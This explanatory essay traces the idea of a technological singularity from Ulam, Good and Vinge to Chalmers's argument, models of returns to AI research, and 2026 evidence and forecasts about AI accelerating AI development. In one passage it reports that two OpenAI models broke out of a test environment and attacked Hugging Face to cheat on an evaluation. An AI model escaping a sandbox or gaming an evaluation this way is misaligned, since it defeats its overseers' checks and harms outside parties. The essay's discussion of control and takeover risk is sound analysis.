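# The Technological Singularity in Vinge and Kurzweil, and the Final Singularity of Spiritual Writers

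## What a singularity is and how the word came to be used of history

The technological singularity is a predicted point at which technology produces greater-than-human intelligence and history changes so much that earlier patterns stop applying. Most versions attribute this to artificial intelligence (AI), others to links between brains and computers or to changes in human biology. The word comes from mathematics and physics. A mathematician applied it to history in print in 1958, the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave it its present sense in the 1980s and 1990s, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized it with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. By 2026 the heads of AI companies were applying it to the present day, though not consistently.

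Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, has described humanity as past the threshold of the singularity, then in the middle of it, and then just short of it. His blog post *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) opens, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." In July 2026 he told a podcast, "We're now, like, in the singularity" (ABC News, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, 2026). *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) adds his next sentence, "This is the moment." *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on another podcast, released on 6 December, he said "we are on the eve of the singularity".

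Altman may have been speaking loosely, but whether any of the three statements is true depends on how the singularity is defined, and the journalists who reported them defined it differently. ABC News defines it as the threshold at which AI can improve itself. Stanciuc defines it as the point where AI-driven change is too fast for people to follow, which depends on the people as much as on the machines. Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, notes that the term has no agreed measurable threshold and no set date.

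### Growth that reaches infinity

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, often because its value goes to infinity. The function 1/x has one at x = 0. SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* adds that an equation no longer gives physically meaningful results at such a point, which is the property that matters for forecasting.

Some kinds of fast growth, including exponential growth, have no singularity. A quantity grows exponentially when it rises at a constant percentage rate. If a quantity x, such as population or computing power, starts at 1 and grows at 1% a year, the equation is dx/dt = 0.01x, where dx/dt is the amount that x gains per year. The solution is x = e^(0.01t), with t in years. This x doubles about every 69 years, reaching about 2.7 after a century and about 22,000 after a thousand years, but it is finite at every date.

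Now let the percentage rate rise with x, so that it is 1% a year when x is 1, 2% when x is 2, and 4% when x is 4. The equation becomes dx/dt = 0.01x², and its solution is x = 100/(100 − t). Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth. The first doubling takes 50 years, the next 25, and the one after that 12.5. These times add up to 100 years, so infinitely many doublings fit into a century.

| Year | Exponential growth | Hyperbolic growth |
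|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 75 | 2.12 | 4 |
| 87.5 | 2.40 | 8 |
| 99 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 100 | 2.72 | no finite value |

Any power of x above 1, not just the square, gives an infinite value at a finite date. A power only slightly above 1 delays that date. With x to the power 1.1 and the same starting rate, it moves from year 100 to year 1,000. Whether a quantity reaches infinity at a finite date therefore depends largely on whether its growth rate stays constant or rises as it grows.

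No real quantity could follow the hyperbolic curve to its end. After thirty doublings x has passed a billion, about three seconds remain before year 100, and the next doubling has to happen in half that time. By then x depends on something the equation leaves out, such as food, energy or the time it takes to run an experiment. Just past year 100 the formula gives nonsensical negative values, such as x = −100 at year 101. The infinity therefore shows that the equation cannot hold all the way to year 100, and does not describe an event. If the curve fits well, it gives a latest date by which the trend has to break, but it does not indicate whether the break will be a leap, a levelling-off or a collapse.

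Exponential growth does not reach infinity in a finite time, but it still has limits. *Appendix L*, an essay about Kurzweil on Michael Bess's website, gives the example of a nuclear chain reaction, which stops doubling when it has consumed its fuel or blown the fuel apart. The essay argues that every real exponential process similarly ends by exhausting or disrupting itself.

### The event horizon

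The other source of the metaphor is the black hole, which forms when a massive enough star collapses so far that nothing in the region around it can escape, not even light. The boundary of that region is called the event horizon. The singularity itself is at the centre, where the equations of general relativity give an infinite density. The Long Now Foundation, which credits Vinge with applying the metaphor to human events, quotes the physicist Stephen Hawking's remark that the laws of science and the ability to predict would break down there.

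A black hole has a singularity at its centre, where the equations give an infinity. Around it lies a surface, the event horizon, where nothing is infinite but past which an outside observer cannot see. Writers who speak of a singularity in history have mostly had the horizon in mind, although the word refers to the centre.

The writer Kevin Kelly, on his blog The Technium, doubted that a singularity was the best explanation of the change that computers and the web were bringing. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, answered that the metaphor was the event horizon and that "discussions of infinity are not relevant." He conceded that exponential growth is smooth and that its curve looks the same everywhere. In his example, only a few thousand scientists cared when the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 20,000 and then to 40,000.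 When the network grew from 10 million to 20 million and then to 40 million ten years later, the curve had the same shape but the consequences were far larger.

The reply works, but if the curve has no special point, the horizon is wherever the consequences become large enough to count as a transformation. People who agree on every number can still disagree about where that is. Kurzweil accepted that his singularity "is not a discrete event." News coverage has tended to omit this. Quiroz-Gutierrez contrasts Altman's gradual change with an "unmistakable break" in Kurzweil's version, which is close to the opposite of what Kurzweil wrote in 2006.

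Altman's blog post of 2025 also uses the image of the horizon, and adds that life so far is "much less weird than it seems like it should be." This fits the physics rather well, since a traveller falling into a large black hole would notice nothing unusual when crossing the horizon. If crossing feels like nothing, the claim that we have crossed is hard to test, because an ordinary week is no evidence against it.

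Other authors fit curves to the history of the universe and look for the date at which their formula stops giving finite values. The lesson of the numerical example about broken formulas applies directly to them, but not to Kurzweil, whose curves never reach infinity.

### Ulam's report of a conversation

The historical use of the word goes back to an obituary of John von Neumann, the Hungarian-born mathematician who helped to found game theory and the theory of computing, and who died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958), a friend of 25 years, devoted one sentence to a conversation they had about the "ever accelerating progress of technology" and changes in how people live. Ulam wrote that the two together made it look as if "some essential singularity in the history of the race" lay ahead, after which human life could not go on in its familiar form.

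In this one sentence, Ulam gives no date or mechanism and does not mention thinking machines, although von Neumann spent part of his last years on the theory of automata and the workings of the nervous system. The sentence directly follows von Neumann's remark that humanity might one day lose its curiosity about science. The subject seems to have been how far technology might change human life and interests.

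It is not clear whether the word "singularity" was Ulam's or von Neumann's, because Ulam was summarising and used no quotation marks. Both men would have known the technical term "essential singularity", a point near which a function settles towards no value, not even infinity. Read strictly, that suggests wild behaviour more than runaway growth, but a passing phrase in an obituary probably should not be read so strictly. In keeping with the mathematical reading, Ulam also wrote that von Neumann's enormous knowledge of history shaped his forecasts through "a sort of analytic continuation", a method of extending a function beyond the region where it is already known. Singularities obstruct that method. Ulam recorded that the forecasts were mostly right about the Second World War but wrong about the calamity von Neumann expected almost immediately afterwards.

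The idea of superhuman minds had a separate origin. In the 1960s the British statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines. Vinge later combined Good's idea with Ulam's word. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* dates his first use of the singularity in print to *Omni* magazine in January 1983. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) quoted Ulam's sentence and observed that von Neumann appeared to have had normal progress in mind, whereas Vinge himself considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity.

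### Three schools

The word came to cover enough different ideas that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, tried to separate them in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog (2007). He found three schools and distinguished a modest core claim from a strong one in each.

The school of accelerating change, to which Yudkowsky assigned Kurzweil, holds that advances in technology speed up further advances, so people are wrong to expect only about as much change as they have seen in their own lifetimes. Its strong claim is that this acceleration follows smooth, usually exponential curves, which let forecasters predict with fair precision when new technologies, including AI, will arrive.

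Vinge's school is called the event horizon. It holds that human brains have produced all progress so far, and that once technology improves on those brains, the future will differ in kind from anything in the past. In the strong form of this view, the future becomes absolutely unpredictable. Yudkowsky illustrated this with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. To know where it would move, a person would have to play chess at its level. Kurzweil uses the same image from physics but rejects the strong claim, since he thinks seeing past the horizon is difficult but not impossible.

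The school of the intelligence explosion, which Yudkowsky traced to Good and to which he himself belonged, emphasizes a feedback loop. Intelligence makes technology, and if technology can make greater intelligence, each gain helps to produce the next. The strong claim is that the loop behaves like a nuclear chain reaction, with every improvement triggering, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If each improvement triggers 0.9 others, a single improvement leads to a total of ten and the process dies out. If each triggers 1.1, the fiftieth round alone brings more than a hundred. When every round takes equally long, this growth is exponential. When smarter designers also finish their rounds sooner, the doublings come closer and closer together, as they do in the hyperbolic example. Yudkowsky expected physical limits to stop the ascent eventually, as *Appendix L* does,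 but only after it had produced minds vastly more powerful than human ones. The comparison with a chain reaction cannot show how high those limits are.

Yudkowsky's main point was that the three core claims support one another but the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, someone might forecast the year 2099 by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. This forecast contradicts the strong event-horizon claim because it predicts what superhuman minds will achieve. It also contradicts the strong explosion claim, because such minds would work at the speed of transistors and outpace the old curve. The strong event-horizon and explosion claims also conflict with each other, though Yudkowsky did not spell this out, because anyone who says the loop will run all the way to superintelligence is predicting events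 in a period that no one can predict if the strong event-horizon claim is true.

He wrongly credited Vinge with coining the word, which Ulam had used 25 years before Vinge's piece in *Omni*. The division still helps make sense of Altman's statements. On the accelerating-change view, there is no threshold to be in or on the eve of, so neither statement means much. The event-horizon view fits his December statement better. In 凤凰网's *山姆奥特曼最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese version of the podcast interview, Altman gives his impression that people in 2000 could predict 2020 fairly accurately and that people in 2020 could roughly make out 2025, but he says he cannot now predict with confidence what will happen in 2029. By his estimate, how far ahead people can predict has shrunk from twenty years to about three, so the horizon has not yet reached the present.

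December again fits the intelligence-explosion view better. In that interview, Altman described full recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research behind its own more capable successors, as a button that nobody had yet pushed. Sanders quotes him calling for limits on "how fast and how far that is allowed to go." ABC News tied the July statement to self-improving AI, but the words it quotes from Altman do not mention it. Just before the July podcast, according to OpenAI, two of its models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in order to cheat on an evaluation. Brian Jackson of the Info-Tech Research Group told Quiroz-Gutierrez that this fell short of a singularity because the AI had not set its own goals and could not sustain itself. None of Yudkowsky's schools requires that kind of independence for a singularity.

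All of these definitions concern what machines can do or what people can foresee. Another group of writers places the decisive event in consciousness. The earliest of them, the French Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin and the Indian philosopher Sri Aurobindo, both died before Ulam's obituary appeared. The American Ken Wilber and José Díez Faixat, who dates a "final Singularity" to 2217, came later. *Appendix L* links the two groups through a belief it attributes to both Kurzweil and Teilhard, that history is moving towards a predetermined end.

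## I. J. Good's intelligence explosion

Good was the chief statistician in Alan Turing's code-breaking team during the Second World War. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever." His argument adds one premise, that designing machines is one of these activities. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than any person could. Since people would have designed the first one, it could design a machine better than itself.

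Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people ever need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control." This proviso concerns whether people benefit, since a machine that was not docile could design its successors just as well. Good also expected the machine itself to explain how to control it, so people would have to trust it before they knew how to control it.

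Good's definition is stricter than his argument requires. A machine that was bad at law and poetry but better than anyone at designing AI would start the same loop of self-improvement, and forecasters now mostly ask when AI will reach that narrower level.

Good thought that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built within the twentieth century, and that human survival depended on building one early. He expected it to come from a better understanding of the brain. In part of the paper, he develops a "subassembly theory" of how the brain stores meaning and memories, adapted from the psychologist Donald Hebb's idea that groups of neurons work as units. He was wrong about the date, and AI has so far come mostly from training large networks on data. Neither mistake affects his argument for an intelligence explosion, which assumes the machine already exists.

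### Chalmers's reconstruction

The philosopher David Chalmers rebuilt the argument in separate steps. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) writes "AI" for a machine of human-level intelligence, "AI+" for one above that level and "AI++" for one far above it, or superintelligence. There are three premises:

1. There will be AI before long, absent defeaters.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, absent defeaters.
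3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after, absent defeaters.

Chalmers concludes that, absent defeaters, there will be AI++ before too long. "Before long" can mean within centuries and "soon after" within decades, so he commits himself to much less than Good did.

He supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a physical system that a computer could in principle emulate, and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers should be able to produce it too. The second premise depends on how people build AI. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but refining that method does not produce much more. If people instead reach AI by programming or machine learning, they can extend the method with better algorithms and more computing power. The third premise is Good's loop, in which AI+ extends the method further than people could, and its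 successors do the same.

A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to make more intelligent ones. Chalmers includes disasters such as nuclear war, a lack of inclination to build the next system, and active prevention. He considered obstacles of this kind the most serious. Allowing for defeaters makes the argument hard to refute, because anyone can blame one if no explosion occurs, but the qualification is reasonable. The forecasts of late 2026 include it too, usually as an assumption that nobody deliberately slows development.

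Diminishing returns could make the third premise false even without a defeater, because machines might keep improving themselves but by less each time. Chalmers addresses this problem by assuming that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligence. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10% more capable. If every later generation also adds 10%, capability rises without limit. If the gains are instead 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, halving each time, the total gain never exceeds about 21%. Good's premises establish only that each generation is better than its designer, which is true in both cases. Whether there is an explosion depends on how large the improvements are and how quickly they come.

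### Returns to research

In a simple model, whether the loop runs away depends on the returns to research. Let S be the capability of AI software and I the total research that has gone into it so far, and suppose that S = I^r, where r measures the returns. Doubling I then multiplies S by 2^r, which is about 2.8 if r = 1.5 and about 1.6 if r = 0.7.

While people do the research, I grows with the number of researchers and the hours they work. Once AI does all of it, the amount of research per year depends on the AI's capability, and in suitable units dI/dt = S.

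To double S, the total I has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. The researchers are also twice as capable, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r)/2 times as long as the last. Doublings therefore speed up when r is above 1, come at a steady pace when r = 1, and slow down when r is below 1. The corresponding growth equation is dS/dt = r × S^(2 − 1/r). Growth is hyperbolic when the exponent on S exceeds 1, which happens only when r is above 1.

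If the first doubling takes one year, the model gives these times:

| Returns r | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | First ten doublings together | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.79 years | 0.13 years | 4.4 years | runaway, with a limit at about 4.8 years |
| 1 | 1 year | 1 year | 10 years | exponential growth |
| 0.7 | 1.35 years | 14.5 years | 53 years | slowdown |

The limit at r = 1.5 is the sum of 1 + 0.79 + 0.63 + 0.5 and so on, which approaches about 4.8 as terms are added but never passes it. As with any hyperbolic curve, something outside the equation has to break the trend before that date.

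Ideas get harder to find in every row of the table. Even at r = 1.5, each doubling takes about 1.6 times as much research as the last. The runaway happens because the researchers improve faster than the problems get harder. To rule out an explosion, a critic therefore has to show that ideas get harder to find fast enough to offset the researchers' improvement.

The length of the first doubling also matters. If it takes a month instead of a year, then at r = 0.7 the first ten doublings take about four and a half years, almost the same as in the runaway case with a one-year start. Software would become a thousand times more capable in either case, and only later would the slowdown at r = 0.7 set it apart from the runaway case. Predicting whether the next five years will transform history therefore requires knowing the starting speed and the ceiling on improvement as much as it requires knowing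 r.

### Estimates of r, and the bottlenecks

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) of the research organisation Forethought argue that r could well be above 1 in a case where the supply of computer chips stays fixed and only software improves. Their evidence is the past record of how much research went into AI algorithms and how much more efficient the algorithms became. Much of it draws on 2024 estimates by Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and a colleague at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI.

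Those estimates vary a good deal between fields, and the central figure for the chess program Stockfish is below 1. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) put r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a central estimate of 1.2. In the simple model, an r of 0.4 makes each doubling take nearly three times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes one year, the limit comes after about two and a half years with an r of 3.6, and after about nine years with an r of 1.2. The central estimate favours an explosion, but the range is too wide to be conclusive.

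Davidson and Houlden's own model also includes the initial jump in speed when AI takes over the research, a ceiling on how good software can get, and the diminishing returns from having many researchers work in parallel. They estimate about a 60% chance that full automation would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. They got these figures by running their judgements about uncertain inputs through the model, so the figures are only as reliable as those judgements.

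David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, defines the singularity hypothesis as the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, he argues that its defenders, including Chalmers, have not justified the growth it requires. One of his reasons is that good ideas become harder to find. His example is Moore's law, which now takes about eighteen times as many researchers to sustain as it did in the early 1970s.

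The example is weaker than it looks. Research effort rose eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings, and over the same decades the number of transistors on a chip doubled about twenty times. Output therefore doubled roughly five times for each doubling of effort, which makes r about 5. Research on chips needs factories and equipment as well as ideas, and software may behave differently. Still, although ideas were getting harder to find, an r of about 5 would produce a runaway if the chips could do the research.

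Thorstad argues more convincingly that a short burst of acceleration is not enough for a singularity. Human population growth accelerated for much of the period from 1800 to 2000, and the result was impressive, but it was not a singularity. Good's loop has to keep running through many generations of machines, and an estimate of r from past data covers only the range of capability researchers have already reached. If r falls as the easy improvements run out, doublings can speed up at first and then slow down.

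The other main objection is that AI research also requires experiments on expensive computers, and a clever machine would have to wait for the results as people do. To include this in the model, suppose that research per year is proportional to the square root of labour and the square root of computing power, a form of what economists call a Cobb–Douglas function. If computing power is fixed, researchers who are twice as capable do only 1.41 times as much research. At r = 1.5, each doubling of S then takes about 12% longer than the last, so progress slows down instead of running away. A runaway now requires r to be above 2, and the middle estimate is only 1.2.

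Eth and Davidson discuss this bottleneck and another, that training a new AI system from scratch takes months. They reply that better algorithms have historically also made experiments and training runs more efficient. If a doubling of S halves the computing power that each experiment uses, the same chips can run twice as many experiments. Labour and experiments then double together, and the threshold for r goes back to 1.

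Whether the reply works depends on which experiments matter. If researchers can learn most of what they need from small tests, cheaper tests help a great deal. But some ideas work in small models and fail in large ones. If only tests at the scale of the best current systems are informative, and those systems keep getting larger, the number of useful experiments may hardly increase. Training time involves a similar trade-off. A laboratory can use a more efficient algorithm to finish a run sooner or to make a better model in the same time, but it cannot get the full benefit of both.

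A Google DeepMind study of June 2026 describes another route to superintelligence, which does not need r to be above 1. According to the summary in 新智元's *谷歌官宣3万字路线图* (2026), superintelligence could emerge even if no single model ever rose above the human level, as long as computing power kept growing. A thousand copies of a human-level system, multiplying tenfold every year, would become a hundred million after five years, and they could share what they learn and think much faster than people. The study sets a high bar for superintelligence, comparable to what tens of thousands of experts could do in ten years. On this account, the extra intelligence comes from hardware and the number of copies, and the returns to software research only affect how soon it arrives. The article also lists six obstacles identified in the study.

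### Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

By late 2026, outsiders could check part of Good's argument against data from inside AI companies. AI writes much of the code at these companies, so Good's loop of machines improving machines exists in some form. It is less clear whether the loop speeds up progress overall, and the two companies that have published the most on this question have reported conflicting evidence.

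In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* reported "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development. It also reported that AI was automating some components of the work but that humans remained involved.

AI could do a lot of the work in a research project without speeding it up much. If coding took up 30% of the project's time and AI made it instantaneous, the project would finish only about 1.4 times as fast. If the main constraint was waiting for computers, the project might not finish any sooner.

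A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, sounded more impressed with recursive self-improvement, describing it as a major factor behind the laboratory's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, and that Kavukcuoglu credited self-improvement with both better models and the faster schedule. He did not claim that the process runs on its own, and he said humans would continue to oversee it.

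The two statements do not strictly contradict each other. Kavukcuoglu used "recursive self-improvement" to mean AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, a much weaker idea than Good's machine, which designs them itself. A company can also release models more often without its best model improving any faster, and the interview came after several more weeks of work. But "major factor" and "no significant acceleration" are still hard to reconcile, and the October finding was at least based on a stated assessment.

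The strongest evidence of a speed-up comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, placed staff there for eleven weeks, from August to October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the study took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people and drew on about fifteen interviews and internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment beyond free use of the models. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times.

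The published estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many benchmarks into one score. On that index, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

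METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to make a model, did not explain the change. They also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the coming year. That would be an important reply to the objection about experiments, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers have METR's word that this evidence supports the conclusion, and METR adds that much of it could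 plausibly be interpreted in more than one way.

Mowshowitz also notes that the case depends on including models that Anthropic has not released. The public models alone could be read as showing a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise an unchanged pace. This may partly explain why outsiders had not expected the result. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who follows the question closely, had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

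A doubling of overall progress would imply a much larger speed-up in researchers' labour. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates this speed-up in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Capability depends on both training compute and algorithms. If the two used to contribute equally and compute keeps growing as before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra allows for two to three times. Algorithmic progress in turn depends on labour and experiments. If these matter equally, as in the Cobb–Douglas example, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of that figure, or between four and nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster, so her final guess is about ten times.

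Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times, which Cotra finds a surprisingly good match. There is some reason to doubt the match. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people answer such questions badly. Cotra's answer would also change considerably with different weights for labour and experiments.

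Anthropic's own threshold for "dramatic acceleration" is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. The company wrote in an investor filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, while Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

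None of this measures r. When AI starts doing research, progress should speed up even if r is well below 1, because AI adds a large new workforce. The model's outcomes differ when the improved AI works on the next doubling. One year at about double speed is equally consistent with runaway progress and a temporary boost. We would need reliable dates for several more doublings to distinguish the two.

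### Forecasts of automated research

The METR assessment changed some forecasts a lot. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario "AI 2027" in 2025, forecasts when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive. It defines this roughly as the point when a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the world's best human team without AI. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had hardly changed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the superhuman researcher soonest, gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

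Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all forecast that it would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development substantially. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They calculate from METR's figures that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. In their most aggressive model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%.

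They reached the new date by several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extension of "research taste", the skill of choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Extension of the speed-up that each point of capability brings | July or December 2027 |
| Extension of Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | late 2027 |
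| Exponential extension of the speed-up that staff report | mid-2028 |

The agreement is less impressive than it seems because all the methods extend recent trends, most of the data comes from one company, and METR's estimate was the biggest single influence on the forecast. The full model gave a later date when the forecasters also required it to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May. They published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors, but thought these very unlikely to overturn the main conclusion.

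Their record so far is mixed. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and by July they had raised that estimate to about 75%. In November they estimated that the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. They had overestimated the speed of capabilities progress in general, then underestimated the speed of the feedback loop. That is some reason to take the surprise seriously, but also to doubt how precisely anyone can forecast the next step.

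Patel (2026), a podcaster, has moved in the same direction. Earlier in the year he thought superintelligence was the better part of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years at most, and the best experts in every field by 2030. This is in good part because AI has advanced so fast in fields such as mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. One reader replied that he used AI at work every day and saw nothing like this. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) grants that current models lack some basic ability to learn, which makes them less productive in ordinary jobs. AI research may be easier to automate than those jobs because so much of it ends in a measurable score, but METR's finding covers only well-specified tasks, which do not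 include choosing a research direction.

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, goes further. In an interview with Patel (2026), he puts the chance of a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year at one in three, if development does not slow down.

Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. He helped produce the Epoch AI estimates of r that the Forethought papers use, so he knows the case for an intelligence explosion well. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate with Kokotajlo hosted by Patel (2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that yields AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put it above 50%. They agreed that this difference was not huge and that even a 20% chance justified a serious plan. Their central expectations differ much more. Erdil's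 median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil expects AI that year that can beat any video game on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

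## Vernor Vinge and the limit of prediction

Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University, came to the singularity through a problem in writing science fiction. His story "Bookworm, Run!" (1966) is about a chimpanzee made highly intelligent by a link to a computer. The obvious sequel would have been about the first human to get the same treatment, but Vinge never wrote it. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online encyclopedia about AI alignment, quotes Vinge's account of how he extended present technology in a straightforward way and found himself "precipitated over an abyss."

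Vinge told the magazine *Locus* in 2001 that he first used the term "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. The following January he published the idea in a piece of about 900 words for *Omni*. He wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach "a kind of singularity", as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. His first image was therefore the centre, although the property he borrowed, that nobody outside can see in, belongs to the event horizon. He thought the problem already troubled science-fiction writers. To set a realistic story more than a century ahead, he wrote, "one needs a nuclear war in between", so that the world remains intelligible.

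Vinge gets around the problem in his novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) by leaving the event out. Its characters travel into the far future inside spheres in which time stops, and come out to find that everyone else vanished in the twenty-third century. They argue about whether something killed humanity or humanity turned into something greater. The travellers who left last own by far the most advanced machines, but even they left too early to know what happened. In his introduction to Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993), a magazine version of the essay that made the idea famous, the writer Stewart Brand said he first met the idea in this novel.

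### The essay of 1993

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, written for a NASA symposium in March 1993, Vinge predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He saw four ways such intelligence could arise. Computers could become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large networks, together with their users, could wake up as a single intelligence. The links between people and computers could become so close that the users would count as superhuman. Biologists could also find ways to improve the human intellect directly.

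The first three depend largely on better hardware, and Vinge based his date on the steady improvement of computers. A friend had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising results within thirty years for the past thirty years. To avoid the ambiguity of a relative date, Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. His own thirty years ended in 2023, but the 2030 limit is still about four years away.

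Vinge acknowledged that it was very uncertain how far the hardware had to go. At a workshop in 1992, a minority of participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain. Most expected machines to match the brain in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute much more than people generally believe, in which case the machines could be short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, a factor of a thousand takes about fifteen years and a factor of ten billion about fifty. Counting from 1992, machines would match the brain in about 2007 on the first estimate and 2042 on the second. These dates are 35 years apart, while Vinge's window is only 25 years long.

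Vinge followed Good on what happens next, but gave his own argument for its speed. Natural selection tests a design by letting animals live or die. People can run "what if" experiments in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that run such simulations faster still would be as far beyond people as people are beyond other animals. Vinge called this an exponential runaway, but he expected each new generation of minds to arrive on a shorter time scale than the last, which is closer to hyperbolic growth. The trigger might surprise even the researchers, who would think they were only adjusting some parameters. He left open whether the human era would end within a month or two, or within a day or two.

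The argument supports fast progress in some fields more than in others. A mental experiment is quicker than a real one only when the person already knows enough to get the right answer. Mathematicians can do nearly all their work this way, but a biologist, however fast a thinker, has to give a drug to someone and wait to find out whether it is safe.

Vinge also thought that if the singularity could happen, nobody could stop it. Every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that forbids the work only ensures that someone else gets there first. He thought this would be true even if all governments understood the danger and were terrified of it. His reasoning works well against a ban by one country, but less well against an agreement among all the countries able to build such systems, because a country that can check that its rivals have stopped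 loses much less by stopping too. Vinge did not discuss whether such checks were feasible. He also did not believe that anyone could safely confine a superintelligence once it existed. He did think people could influence how it began, much as someone who sets off an avalanche can choose where to push, though the right place may not be clear.

### Faster minds and different minds

Vinge used the term *weak superhumanity* for a human-level mind that runs faster than a human's. At a million times human speed, such a mind would do about 2,700 years of thinking in a day. *Strong superhumanity* is harder to define, because it involves a different kind of mind. Vinge asked whether a thousand years of "doggy living" would give a dog's mind, running at very high speed, any human insight.

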